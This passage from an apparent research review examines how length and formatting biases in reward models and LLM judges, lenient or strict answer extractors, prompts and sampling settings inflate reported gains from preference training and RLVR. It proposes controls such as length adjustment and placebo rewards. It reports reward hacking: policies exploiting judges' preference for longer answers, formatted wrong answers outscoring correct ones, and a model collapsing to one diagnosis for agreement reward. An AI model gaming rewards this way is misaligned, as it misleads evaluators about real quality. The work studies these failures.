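
### Where the preference for length came from

The reward models favored longer responses more strongly than their training data did. Always choosing the longer response agreed with the recorded preference 56% of the time on WebGPT, 60% on Stack and 63% on RLCD. Across sets of eight responses to the same prompt, the correlation between reward and length was 0.72, 0.55 and 0.67, respectively. Singhal and colleagues found that the reward models learned little from most pairs, and that the longer response had won in most of the pairs they predicted confidently. When the models were confidently wrong, they had usually picked the longer response.

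The link between length and reward depends on what the reward model is for. In the same study, the scores from a reward model trained to prefer harmless responses had a correlation of about −0.3 with length, presumably because a refusal is both short and harmless. PPO with that reward didn't lengthen the responses.

Several attempts to curb length during PPO worked in part. On WebGPT, rescaling the rewards cut the average response from 230 tokens to 128, and the resulting policy still won 49% of comparisons with ordinary PPO. The extra 102 tokens had therefore raised the reward with almost no effect on these judges' preferences. With an explicit length penalty, training did not improve the reward at all on two of the three datasets.

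Changing the preference data gave the most encouraging result. On Stack, the researchers discarded pairs until longer and shorter responses won equally often. The policy trained with the new reward model wrote 148 tokens on average, fewer than the starting model, and beat ordinary PPO 57% of the time. So there was something besides length to learn, at least on that dataset. But on RLCD, the policy trained this way won only 44% of the time, and on WebGPT, the reward model was right 52.6% of the time, barely better than chance.

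### Adjusting a win rate for length

A length-only training run takes about as much compute as the run it checks, while a statistical adjustment needs only the saved comparisons. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) introduced such an adjustment for AlpacaEval after showing how much a one-sentence instruction could change the benchmark's results. GPT-4 Turbo beat its own ordinary responses 64.3% of the time when asked for as much detail as possible, but only 22.9% of the time when asked to be concise.

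Their method fits a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts. The log-odds of a win (the logarithm of the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing) are the sum of three terms:

log-odds = (θₘ − θ_b) + φ × tanh(d/s) + (ψₘ − ψ_b) × γₓ

The first term compares the model, m, with the baseline, b. In the second term, d is the difference in length between their responses and s is the standard deviation of such differences. The tanh function flattens out, so a very large difference has little more effect than a large one. The third term accounts for the difficulty of instruction x. After fitting the regression, the researchers set the length term to zero, convert the remaining log-odds to probabilities and average them over all instructions. The result estimates how often the model would have won if its responses had been as long as the baseline's.

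Adjusting for length lowers the win rate of the detailed version of GPT-4 Turbo from 64.3% to 51.6%. If we treat all instructions as equally difficult, the raw rate corresponds to log-odds of 0.588, of which the length term supplies about 0.524. Setting that term to zero leaves 0.064, which corresponds to a win rate of 51.6%. The adjustment therefore removes 12.7 of the 14.3 points that the one-sentence prompt had gained, or 89%.

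The adjustment raised Claude 3 Opus from 29.0% to 40.4% on the leaderboard and lowered a Mistral model trained on preferences from 34.9% to 30.0%. Open models trained on preferences fell furthest in rank, as one would expect if their training had exploited the judge's bias toward longer answers. The new ranking's correlation with that of Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare anonymous models, rose from 0.94 to 0.98, although with only 38 models the improvement falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.07).

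Length-adjusted scores can still be gamed, and even constant answers have scored well after length control. Dubois and colleagues found another weakness by cutting most of GPT-4's responses to a few characters and leaving only the best ones whole. The altered responses had a raw win rate of 3.7%, but a simple version of the adjustment raised this to 25.9%. Because every short response had lost, the regression attributed the losses to length and predicted that full-length responses would win. The published version limits how much it can attribute to length, which lowers the figure to 12.2%.

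Chatbot Arena has the same problem with human votes. In *Does style matter?* (2024), LMSYS, which then ran the site, added length and three layout features to the Bradley-Terry model behind its rankings. Each feature is the difference between the two responses' values divided by their sum, rescaled so that the coefficients are comparable. Before rescaling, the length feature is 0.02 for a response of 520 tokens against one of 500, and 0.33 for 40 tokens against 20. The fitted coefficients were 0.249 for length, 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. A one-unit increase in the length feature would raise the win rate in an even match from 50% to 56%, while the same increase in the list feature would barely change it.

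That makes layout look unimportant, but the features overlap. When LMSYS left length out, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111, presumably because responses with lists tend to be longer. With all four features in the model, GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th place to 11th and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. The site later extended the method to emoji and emotional tone in LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*

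### Layout with the content held fixed

Layout and content vary together in the responses models write, which limits what regression can show. Editing a response makes it possible to change the layout and keep the content. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) did this in *From Lists to Emojis*. They collected responses that contained a feature such as bold text, removed only that feature, and asked evaluators to choose between the two versions. Each figure below comes from 200 pairs, and an evaluator that ignored layout would choose each version about 50% of the time.

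| Evaluator | Prefers bold | Prefers lists | Prefers emoji |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (judge) | 89.5% | 75.8% | 86.8% |
| Skywork-Critic-Llama-3.1-8B (judge) | 99.3% | 88.8% | 97.3% |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B (reward model) | 98.0% | 50.5% | 55.0% |
| FsfairX-Llama-3-8B (reward model) | 95.5% | 68.5% | 15.0% |
| OffsetBias-RM-Llama-3-8B (reward model) | 77.5% | 84.0% | 28.0% |

All five reward models favour bold text, but they disagree sharply about emoji, so a control for one may be useless for another. The last two rows compare FsfairX with OffsetBias-RM, which is the same model after extra training to remove several other biases. Its preference for bold text weakened but its preference for lists grew, so a fix for some biases can strengthen others.

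Very little data is enough to make a reward model prefer lists. Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model on data from which they had removed every response with a list, and it chose lists 51% of the time. When they added pairs in which the list version was the preferred response, making up 0.7% of the data, the figure rose to 77.5%.

These tests use responses of equal quality, so they don't show whether layout can outweigh a mistake. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tested that. GPT-4o wrote correct and incorrect responses to the same prompts, and each response came in three versions: concise, detailed, and detailed with markdown (the codes for headings, lists and bold text). A reward model then had to prefer the correct response in every combination of versions, where guessing would give 50%.

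| Reward model | Correct response has the richer style | Same style | Incorrect response has the richer style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0% | 71.4% | 56.1% |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% |

Of nearly 40 models, Skywork had the best overall accuracy, but it did worse than guessing when the incorrect response was longer or better formatted. In those cases, its accuracy on mathematics was 28.4%. A policy could evidently get a higher reward from this model by formatting a wrong solution than by correcting it. SOLAR has the opposite bias and is most accurate when the incorrect response is longer or better formatted.

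In one example, a reward model gave 4.48 to a correct one-sentence account of Schrödinger's cat and 4.47 to a version that wrongly described it as an illustration of quantum entanglement. Adding a mention of the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the wrong version raised its score to 4.66, above the correct answer's.

The bias seems to carry over to the policies. Liu and colleagues compared four policies trained with different reward models. Those whose reward models did better in the hardest condition lost less of their score when a chat benchmark controlled for style. The sample is small, but the result is in the expected direction.

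### Where the bias stands in 2026

Many newer judges have a weaker or reversed preference for length, while the preference for layout has lasted longer. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, tested five models released in 2024 and 2025 on pairs of responses that deserved a tie. The longer responses were about 2.8 times the length of the originals and added elaboration but no new facts. The scores below are the share of pairs in which the judge chose the longer or formatted response, minus the share in which it chose the other, so zero means no preference.

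| Judge | Preference for filler | Preference for markdown |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

*Reliability without Validity* (2026), a larger survey, found much less length bias, below 0.011 on MT-Bench for all 21 judges. The paper warns against generalizing this result because the survey used a single set of judging instructions and one fixed measure of length. Soumik's filler pairs are a harsher test because the added text has no value. They show that a judge can appear unbiased on ordinary responses and still favor padded ones.

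*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) provides the best evidence for the models of late 2026. The study used 500 pairs of answers to mathematics and science questions. Both answers in a pair were meant to be correct, but one was clearer. GPT-4-Turbo then padded one of them. The judges, which included GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, were all instructed to ignore length. GPT-3.5 Turbo had favored padding, but all five judges from 2026 penalized it. When the clearer answer was padded, each of the five changed its verdict often enough to meet the study's standard for bias, which is at least 5 more changes per 100 pairs than when a judge sees the same pair twice. Some of those changes may be justified, since padding can make a clear answer less clear.

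If a judge penalizes padding, lengthening the starting model's responses will explain none of a gain, and part of the gain may come from shorter responses. The natural control is then to shorten the starting model's responses without changing their content. Which answer the researcher pads also matters. Lukassen and colleagues point out that an earlier benchmark padded only the worse answer, which made a judge that penalizes padding look robust or even accurate.

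A judge that penalizes padding can still reward length if its instructions favor it, as with the rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues studied. The reward models in the two tables above also date from 2024, so they may differ from current reward models as much as the old judges differ from current judges.

### When a longer answer is a better answer

All these adjustments face the objection that length and layout sometimes make an answer better. An explanation that covers an important exception needs more words than one that omits it, and installation steps are better given as a numbered list. If training taught the model to write such answers, controlling for length and layout will remove part of a real improvement. Singhal and colleagues acknowledge that length may be legitimate to optimize, and LMSYS warns that it may correlate with real quality, for example when a response to a reasoning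 question includes the steps.

How much of a gain a length adjustment wrongly removes depends on why responses differ in length. Suppose each relevant fact takes 20 tokens and adds 0.1 to the log-odds of winning, while padding adds nothing. If the longer responses in the data are longer only because they contain more facts, the regression will attribute a gain of 0.1 to every 20 tokens. A trained model that adds five facts gains 0.5 in log-odds, enough to win 62% of comparisons with an otherwise equal opponent. The adjustment then lowers its win rate to 50%, although the whole gain came from facts. If the extra length is instead padding that the judge likes, the same calculation gives the right answer, and the saved verdicts and lengths don't show which case applies.

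The adjustment can also remove too little of the effect of length. If a trained model's responses are longer than the baseline's by about the same amount on every instruction, the regression can hardly separate the effect of length from the effect of the model. Because Dubois and colleagues limited the length term, the regression then attributes most of the gain to the model.

So researchers need responses in which length and content vary separately. Soumik's test therefore includes a second kind of pair, which matches a full answer with the same answer cut to about 40% of its length. All five judges chose the full answer in 88–100% of these pairs, including Claude Sonnet 4, which slightly favored answers without filler. A blanket correction for length would be a mistake for that judge, because it rewards completeness. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the full answer every time but also strongly preferred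 filler, so only part of its preference for length should be corrected.

Another way to decide what to correct is to compare judges with human readers. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite responses to make them longer or turn them into lists. They then had the model reverse each change, and compared the two rewritten versions so that quirks of the rewriting would affect both. Three people voted on each of 100 pairs per feature. The reward models chose lists about as often as people did, and disagreed with the majority on only 12.6% of pairs. Training the reward models to resist lists raised disagreement to 17.3%, while training them to resist length lowered disagreement by 3.4 percentage points. So the reward models' preference for lists mostly matched these readers' judgments, but part of their preference for length did not.

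Soumik's readers responded differently to layout. They chose the markdown version 57% of the time, while four of the five judges chose it 73–97% of the time. Soumik had only two readers and 30 pairs, so Bharadwaj and colleagues have the stronger evidence, but they tested only lists and used different questions and models. Whether a preference for layout is excessive probably depends on the kind of question, so it is worth checking on the questions a paper uses.

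Human approval can also settle only the claim that users will like the new responses better, in which case a layout they like is part of the improvement. It is weak evidence of better reasoning or safer advice. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji gave deliberately flawed answers to human and model evaluators, who sometimes rated answers with factual errors above short or ungrammatical ones. In medicine, *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) found that the preferred responses were longer and that preference was negatively related to the criteria most important for safety. A better way to test claims about reasoning or safety is to check the content, for example by counting correct statements or seeing whether the advice includes a necessary warning. *Style Outweighs Substance* compared judges' preferences with its concrete measures of alignment on a large scale and found no correlation.

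When a direct check is impossible, a researcher can rewrite the starting model's responses to match the length and layout of the trained model's, and rewrite the trained model's responses to match the starting model's. Suppose the original responses score 40 before training and 60 after, the old content in the new form scores 50, and the new content in the old form scores 46. Form alone then explains 50% of the gain and content alone explains 30%. The other 4 points, or 20%, appear only when both change. The researcher also has to check that the rewrites kept the content, especially the shortened ones. If the researcher can't cut the new responses to the old length without losing facts, at least some of the added length carried information, and a length-adjusted score will understate the improvement.

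## Does the untrained model catch up when it is prompted and read properly?

Length and layout can sway a judge, but they should matter much less when a program checks the final answer. A reported gain can still be too large if the starting model's score understated what it could do. The answer extractor may have missed correct answers, or the prompt and sampling settings may have suited only the trained model.

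Better measurement can raise both models' scores, so the error in the gain is a difference:

overstated gain = rise in the starting model's score − rise in the trained model's score

In the earlier example of answer placement, extracting answers carefully raised the starting score by 13 points and the trained score by 2, so the original gain of 20 points was overstated by 11. Correcting only the starting score would give a gain of 7 points instead of the correct 9. Both corrections are easy to measure if someone has saved both models' responses, and hard otherwise.

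### Reading the same responses twice

In *Same Answer, New Box*, Lyu (2026) measured both terms for models trained with RLVR, mostly on mathematics. Researchers often test such models on other subjects and take a gain there as a sign that the training transfers.

One question from ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science test, asks for an average speed. The starting model, Qwen2.5-7B, ends its response with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s." The trained model ends with the letter B in a box. Both are right, but an extractor that checks only the box marks the starting model wrong. With that extractor, the trained model's measured gain across 500 ARC-Challenge questions is 30.6 points.

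Lyu then scored the same responses with a fixed extractor, which applies the same rules to both models. It accepts a letter that is boxed, that stands alone on a line, or that follows a cue such as "the answer is" or "option". If it finds none of these, it marks the response wrong. With this extractor, the gain is 9.8 points. The calculation is simple:

format gain = reported gain − gain under the fixed extractor

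format share = format gain / reported gain

The format gain here is 20.8 points, and the format share is 68%. A small program can compute both figures from saved text, so there is no need to train or run a model.

Even 9.8 points is probably too high. The fixed extractor found no answer in 56 of the starting model's responses, compared with 7 of the trained model's. Most of the 56 wrote out a whole option on its own line, which the rules don't cover. Other ways of reading the same responses give very different gains:

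| What reads the responses | Gain from training |
|---|---|
| Two public extractors that look only in the box | +30.6 |
| Lyu's fixed extractor | +9.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math's extractor (the box first, then letters in the text) | +1.0 |
| simple-evals' extractor (a line beginning "Answer:") | −1.8 |
| Language models reading whole responses (80 questions) | 0.0 |

The last row has a margin of error of several points because it covers only 80 questions. Still, training seems to have barely changed how many of them the model could answer.

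Lyu repeated the exercise with more models, tests, prompts and extractors, but kept only comparisons with a clearly positive reported gain, because a format share means little when the gain is close to zero. The fixed extractor also had to find answers in at least half of each model's responses, and the rates for the two models being compared had to be within 20 points of each other. That left 46 comparisons from four pairs of 7B models, on ARC-Challenge and two broad knowledge tests, MMLU and MMLU-Pro. The average gain was 22.5 points with the public extractors and 4.0 with the fixed one, so the pooled format share is 82%, with a 95% interval of 77% to 87%. Including every comparison with a nonzero gain lowers the share to 75%.

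The cause is where the models put their answers. Of the multiple-choice responses that the fixed extractor could read, 27% from the starting models contained a box, compared with 58% from the trained models. The format share is only slightly lower when the prompt asks for a box (79%) than when it doesn't (86%). In mathematics, the subject of the training, the starting and trained models both boxed about 96% of their readable answers, and the format gain for box-only extractors was close to zero. These results therefore cast much more doubt on transfer to other subjects than on the gains in mathematics.

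Because Lyu wrote the fixed extractor, its rules could have produced the result. As a check, two language models read 2,720 of the responses without being shown the correct answer or which model had written each one, and a third settled their disagreements. Their readings give a format share of 77%. They agreed with the fixed extractor on 98.6% of the responses in which the extractor found an answer. They found answers in about a tenth of the responses where the extractor had found none, and those answers were correct more often for the trained models. The sample is too small to show whether 77% and 82% really differ, and no person has read the responses.

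### Where the 82% does not apply

The format share depends on the extractor used to measure the gain. It is 85% and 83% for the two extractors that read only boxed answers, but 56% for the Qwen2.5-Math extractor, which already finds many of the starting models' unboxed answers.

Lyu generated new responses with new prompts and did not decompose any published gain. The four trained models come from one group's SimpleRL releases, and the paper for the main release, *SimpleRL-Zoo*, describes an evaluation script built on Qwen2.5-Math's code. The 82% is therefore not an estimate for that paper's figures. But the same problem could affect many other releases. Lyu surveyed 18 releases and found 17 results on multiple-choice tests outside the training subject. Thirteen of these results came from extracting answers from generated text, and the method was not given for three releases.

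The result also disappeared on a larger pair, Qwen2.5-32B and a version trained with a different recipe (DAPO), where the format share was 2.1% (interval −18.5% to 19.9%). Lyu had declared in advance that a share below 40% on this pair would limit the finding to models of 7B and below. The 32B starting model boxed nearly every answer when prompted to, so an extractor that reads only boxed answers could miss few of them. One pair can't show whether the difference comes from size, the training recipe or the starting model.

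A pilot experiment raises a harder question about what counts as format. It used another prompt with Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MMLU, and the format share was only 31%, compared with 86–88% under the two main prompts. A score is the product of two numbers:

score = share of responses with a readable answer × accuracy among those responses

In the pilot, the fixed extractor could read 54.8% of the starting model's responses and 75.8% of the trained model's. Among those, accuracy was 55.8% and 56.7%. The scores were therefore about 30.6% and 43.0%, a gain of 12.4 points that came almost entirely from stating an answer more often. Lyu's formula doesn't count this as format gain, because no answer was there to be found. It is a useful improvement for anyone who needs an answer, but it is weak evidence that the trained model knows more. (The unanswered questions may also have been harder, so the starting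 model might have got fewer of them right.)

A looser extractor isn't necessarily fairer. Lyu tried one that falls back on loose patterns, such as any token after an equals sign. On one set of responses, it found answers in 99.8% of the trained model's responses but only 80.4% of the starting model's, so it gave the trained model far more extra credit. It put the format share at 55%, compared with 88% for the fixed extractor. It makes sense to report how often an extractor finds an answer for each model, since a large difference may mean it favors one of them.

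### When the reward requires a format

Lyu studied finished models, but researchers who train their own can also see when the format gain appears. Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *Learned Reporting Preferences in RLVR Can Conflict with the Current Request*, trained small models on GSM8K with GRPO. A model earned the reward only if it wrote the correct answer after four hash marks. A strict reader took the first number after the marks. A lenient reader did the same, but used the last number in the response if there was nothing after the marks.

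| Model | Strict score before | Strict score after | Strict gain | Lenient gain | Format share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 11.1% | 75.4% | 64.3 | 4.6 | 93% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 10.2% | 41.5% | 31.3 | 5.2 | 84% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 77.7% | 91.6% | 13.9 | −0.2 | 101% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 65.6% | 85.4% | 19.8 | 4.1 | 79% |

Nearly all of the 64-point gain in the first row came from learning to use hash marks. In a related experiment, Chang and colleagues changed only the required format. Qwen2.5-1.5B gained 69.1 points when it had to use hash marks and 6.9 when it had to use a box, a format it already knew. SmolLM2 was poor at both formats to begin with and gained about 30 points with either.

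Two people also read a sample of responses to judge each one's final answer. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, they found a gain of 2.1 to 4.8 points, depending on how one counts the unclear cases, which is consistent with the lenient reader's 4.6. The sampling error is too large to tell from the human ratings alone whether there was any real gain. The lenient scores, which cover all 1,319 test questions, do show a small gain, with an interval of 2.2 to 7.1 points.

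A learned format can also make a trained model look worse than it is. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B used hash marks in 95% of its responses when asked to. After training with boxes, that share fell by 35 to 74 percentage points in four of five runs, and the model usually wrote a box instead. A strict test that asks for hash marks would therefore understate the effect of training. In an extreme case that Lyu found, the simple-evals extractor gave the trained models exactly 0% in most of the readable comparisons it scored.

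Sometimes a response contains two different answers. When Chang and colleagues tested one of their 7B models on harder mathematics, 67 of its 500 responses had the correct value in a box and a wrong value after the hash marks. In one, the model derived −50 and then wrote 50 after the marks. When an extractor searches the whole response, the score can depend on which answer it extracts.

The share of the gain that comes from format also depends on how long training runs. Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, tracked Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct through training on mathematics. A short run raised its strict score from 5.0% to 17.5% and the share of responses with the required answer tags from 9.2% to 53.3%, while the lenient score changed much less. After 2,000 more steps, the lenient score rose from 30.0% to 40.8%. The gain from the short run was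 therefore mostly format, and longer training added some real improvement.

Du and colleagues also reproduced the short run's effect without changing any weights. They identified directions in the model's internal activations that training had strengthened, most of them linked to formatting such as step breaks and answer delimiters. Adding these directions to the untrained model's activations raised its strict score to 19.2%, slightly above the trained model's, so the explained share is about 114%. This suggests that the short run mainly changed how the model presented its work, although the control isn't fully independent because finding the directions required the trained model.

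### The same error in self-correction

Extraction errors can create a gain even when nobody trains anything. In self-correction, a model answers a question, reviews its own response and answers again. Chen, Qu and Wang (2026), in *The Calibration Floor*, split the resulting change in score into three parts:

total change = content change + correct answers recovered − correct answers lost

The content change covers questions where the extractor could read both answers. A recovered answer is a correct second answer after an unreadable first one, and a lost answer is a correct first answer followed by an unreadable second one. An unreadable answer counts as wrong.

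On MMLU, self-correction raised Qwen3.5-9B's score by 14.5 points, but the content change was only 0.8 points. Some of the recovered answers might be real corrections, because an unreadable first response may have been going to end in a wrong answer. To test this, the researchers kept the text of both responses and forced the model to finish each one with a valid option letter. With every answer readable, the gain fell to 5.3 points. Across the cases with the most unreadable answers, forcing a readable answer removed a median of 71% of the difference between the total change and the content change.

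An even simpler control on GSM8K was to add "Therefore, my final answer is" to a 4B model's unreadable first responses and have the model complete the sentence. This produced the correct answer 63.5% of the time, compared with 19.2% for two full rounds of review. But on two multiple-choice tests, the full review recovered more than this short prompt did, so there it may have done more than get the model to state a final answer.

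Changing the prompts can reverse the conclusion about whether self-correction helps. For Qwen3.5-2B on MMLU, self-correction lowered the score by 5.3 points with one set of prompts and raised it by 8.0 with another. Under the first set, many reviews ran out of tokens before they reached an answer. Under the second, more of the unreadable answers were in the first response, so the review gave the model another chance to give a readable one. Chen and colleagues did find some real effects. A review helped slightly on short factual questions, and the smallest models often changed their answers, usually for the worse.

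### A better prompt as the control

A better extractor can't help if the starting model never states an answer or uses a poor method because of its prompt. The natural control is to change the prompt and leave the weights alone. Chang and colleagues did this for two of their models, with a reworded request and with one worked example. These are the strict scores:

| Model | Untrained, default prompt | Untrained, reworded prompt | Untrained, one example | Trained, default prompt |
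|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 11.1% | 54.4% | 55.5% | 75.4% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 10.2% | 36.9% | 39.7% | 41.5% |

Adding one worked example to the prompt raised the untrained model's score by 69% of the training gain for Qwen and 94% for SmolLM2. The same example hardly changed the trained models' scores, so trained Qwen still led by 16.8 points and trained SmolLM2 by 3.8. Prompting with worked examples, called few-shot prompting, takes almost no effort and is an obvious baseline for a claim that training improved reasoning.

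A control prompt doesn't need to make sense to raise a model's score. Spurious Rewards, a paper mainly about training with random and wrong rewards, reports a test that replaced Qwen's default prompt with lorem ipsum, the meaningless text designers use to fill a page. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose by 19.4 points. The lorem ipsum prompt also beat two prompts from other research groups. In an earlier test, adding the sentence "Let's solve this using Python" raised the 7B model's score by 15.0 points and the 1.5B version's by 24.2.

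Filler text can't teach a model mathematics, so this model must already have had some ability that the default prompt didn't elicit. If a training run or a prompt optimizer gains 15 or 20 points on the same model and test, the new weights or wording may have contributed very little. The result is for one model, though, and the team describes the filler as a prompt it found to give high gains. If it tried several and reported the best, 19.4 points somewhat overstates the gain to expect from filler text.

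Sampling settings also affect scores. Temperature controls how often a model picks less likely words, and top-p limits the choice to the most likely words that together reach a given probability. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, ran nine models on three mathematics tests. Changing the temperature moved scores by up to 15 points, and changing top-p by up to 8. Running the same model on different hardware changed its AIME 2024 score by up to 8 points. That test has only 30 questions, so one answer is worth 3.3 points and some of the movement is chance.

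The same settings may suit one model much better than the other. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend choosing the best temperature and top-p for each model. This is a better test of what training added, provided researchers choose the settings on questions separate from the test questions and search equally hard for both models.

In a standardized re-evaluation of published models, reinforcement learning added little or nothing to models already trained on a stronger model's solutions. It helped untrained base models such as Qwen2.5-Math more. We would expect this if much of the gain comes from learning a test's format, since the models trained on solutions could already present a solution. But those models may also have had less left to learn.

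The token limit can also lower the starting model's score. Lyu could not assess *SimpleRL-Zoo*'s trained version of Qwen2.5-1.5B because nearly all of the starting model's responses reached the limit. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) examined problems that the starting model never solved but on which the limit cut some of its attempts short. These problems accounted for about a tenth of the gain from reinforcement learning, or about a third for training recipes that were themselves constrained by the limit. With 64,000 tokens, the starting models solved some of the ones that the trained models got right, but fewer than half, so a higher limit recovers only part of this gain.

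### A disputed starting score

In May 2025, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu published an essay on seven widely shared papers about reinforcement learning for language models. They compared the score each paper reported for its model before training with the developer's official score or with a standardized evaluation by Hochlehnert and colleagues. Most of the papers reported a starting score that was much too low. In quite a few, the trained model scored below the starting model when the starting model was measured properly.

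The best-known example is the Spurious Rewards paper. It gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B a starting score of 49.4% on MATH-500 and reported gains of 21.4 points from random rewards and 29.1 from correct ones. (The essay quotes 28.8 for correct rewards, from an earlier version.) The standardized evaluation put the same starting model at 64.3%. If the trained models' scores stay the same, the gains shrink considerably:

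| | Trained score | Gain from 49.4% | Gain from 64.3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random rewards | 70.8% | 21.4 | 6.5 |
| Correct rewards | 78.5% | 29.1 | 14.2 |
| Explained share of random rewards | | 74% | 46% |

A higher starting score makes both gains smaller, but it weakens the claim that random rewards are nearly as good as correct ones. The two trained models differ by 7.7 points whichever starting score is used, which is about a quarter of the larger gain in the first column of gains and more than half of the larger gain in the second.

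A reader on the online forum LessWrong made two objections. The first was that Qwen's own report gave the starting model only 55.4%, even with four worked examples, so a score of 49% seemed believable. The essay's authors replied that the 55.4% was for the full MATH dataset, so it wasn't comparable with a MATH-500 score. They added that two other training papers, *Absolute Zero* and *SimpleRL-Zoo*, had measured the same model at 64.8% and 63.6% on MATH-500.

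The second, more serious objection was that the essay corrected the starting score but not the trained scores. A better evaluation might have raised those too, and if it had added the same 14.9 points to every model, the original gains would have been right. The authors agreed that it would be best to re-evaluate all the models in the same way, but said that, as far as they knew, the papers hadn't released the trained weights. They asked researchers to publish individual responses in future. They also accepted the reader's conclusion that the papers had provided too little evidence for their claims, which is weaker than showing the claims to be false.

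The missing number, the second term of the formula for the overstated gain, is how much a better evaluation would raise a trained model's score. It is probably less than 14.9 points, because adding 14.9 to the score of the model trained with correct rewards would give 93.4%, well above the low 80s that Qwen reported for its own instruction-tuned version. If a better evaluation added 5 points to each trained model, the gains would be 11.5 points and, for correct rewards, 19.2. So correct rewards probably did improve on a well-prompted starting model, but by a good deal less than 29 points.

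The prompt may explain more of the low starting score than the extractor does. Under Lyu's prompts, starting models boxed nearly all of their readable answers in mathematics, and the Spurious Rewards team's later experiments showed how much a different prompt could raise this model's score. Evidence from the training itself is needed to tell whether random rewards do anything beyond what a better prompt does.

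### Giving both models the same preparation

Another approach is to give both models the same prompt and measure how much of the gain remains. *Reachability Is Not Realization* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does this for questions that a starting model got wrong by default but answered correctly in at least one of many samples. On GSM8K, the trained model answered 58 of 125 such questions correctly with its own prompt format but only 24 with the starting model's prompt, which kept 41% of the newly correct answers. On DART-Math, another mathematics set, the number fell from 24 of 85 questions to 12, which kept 50%.

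Li and colleagues conclude that format explains only part of the gain. But their test may underestimate the trained model's ability. Chang and colleagues found that training can make a model worse at following a format it used to handle well, so some of the lost answers may reflect an unfamiliar prompt rather than a lack of ability. A fuller comparison would run both models with both prompts and compare each model's better score.

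Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, went further and gave both trained and untrained models extra training before testing them. First, they trained each model with GRPO on a single question with a known answer. Then they trained it on the test questions without the answers, rewarding each response that agreed with the majority of the model's own responses.

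Before practice, fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B led the base model by an average of 27 points, but afterwards the gap almost disappeared. On MATH-500, a version of Llama-3.2-3B rose from 0.6% to 40.5% while its RL-trained counterpart fell from 50.0% to 46.3%, so the gap narrowed from 49.4 points to 5.75. The scores before practice came from the original papers, so some of the initial gap may come from the kind of under-reporting that Chandak and colleagues describe.

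These results show that the base models could nearly catch up without a large set of solved problems. They don't show that a better prompt would have been enough, because the practice is itself reinforcement learning. To check whether the models had just adapted to the particular test questions, Wang and Heckel had them practice on half of MATH-500 and tested them on the other half. The scores were almost the same.

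Practice can also fail by teaching a model to give the same answer almost every time. When the researchers skipped the first step for one model on a medical test, it learned to diagnose appendicitis in 99.93% of its responses. Its reward was nearly perfect because almost every response agreed with the majority, but only 25% of the diagnoses were correct. A paper that uses this method therefore also needs the constant-answer control.

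Some models kept their lead after all the models had been trained for the test. The clearest case was DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which had earlier been trained on written solutions from a much stronger model. The base model's unfamiliarity with the test can't easily explain that lead, since it had received the same test preparation.

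## Would a random or wrong reward have worked as well?

In Wang and Heckel's experiment, untrained models nearly caught up after practice in which most of the feedback was agreement with their own majority answer. If such weak feedback is enough, a gain from reinforcement learning may have little to do with the reward. A placebo-reward control tests this by replacing only the reward and keeping the training questions, algorithm, number of updates and final test the same. The replacement can be a constant, a coin flip, a check that the response contains a box, or a set of wrong labels. Any gain that remains can't come from information about which answers are right.

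### A constant reward in machine translation

Researchers ran this control on translation models well before RLVR had a name. Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019), in *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, took a German-to-English model that had learned from ordinary translations and trained it further with REINFORCE, a simple reinforcement learning method. REINFORCE samples an output and changes the weights in proportion to

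reward × ∇ log P(output)

where ∇ log P(output) is the direction of change that makes the sampled output more probable most quickly. The reward was based on BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for overlap with a human translation. This training raised the model's BLEU score on a test set from 30.31 to 30.73. The researchers then repeated it with a reward of 1 for every output, good or bad, and the score reached 30.72. The explained share is 98%.

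A constant reward shouldn't change the model on average. Suppose the model gives one word a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1. If it samples the common word, the update raises that word's raw score (the number that the model converts into a probability) by 0.1 units. If it samples the rare word, the update lowers the common word's score by 0.9 units. The average change is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0. But nine in ten updates raise the common word's score, and a real run samples only a few words in each context, so it often never samples the rare word and never makes the large decrease that would offset those increases.

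Choshen and colleagues found that the model's most probable words gain probability whatever the reward, which they call the peakiness effect. In a simulation with a constant reward, a single update usually sharpened the distribution. Other simulations suggested that even an informative reward had little chance to matter, because the correct word became the most probable within 100,000 steps only if it started in second place. In the real translation model, when the correct word wasn't already ranked first, it ranked fourth or lower about half the time.

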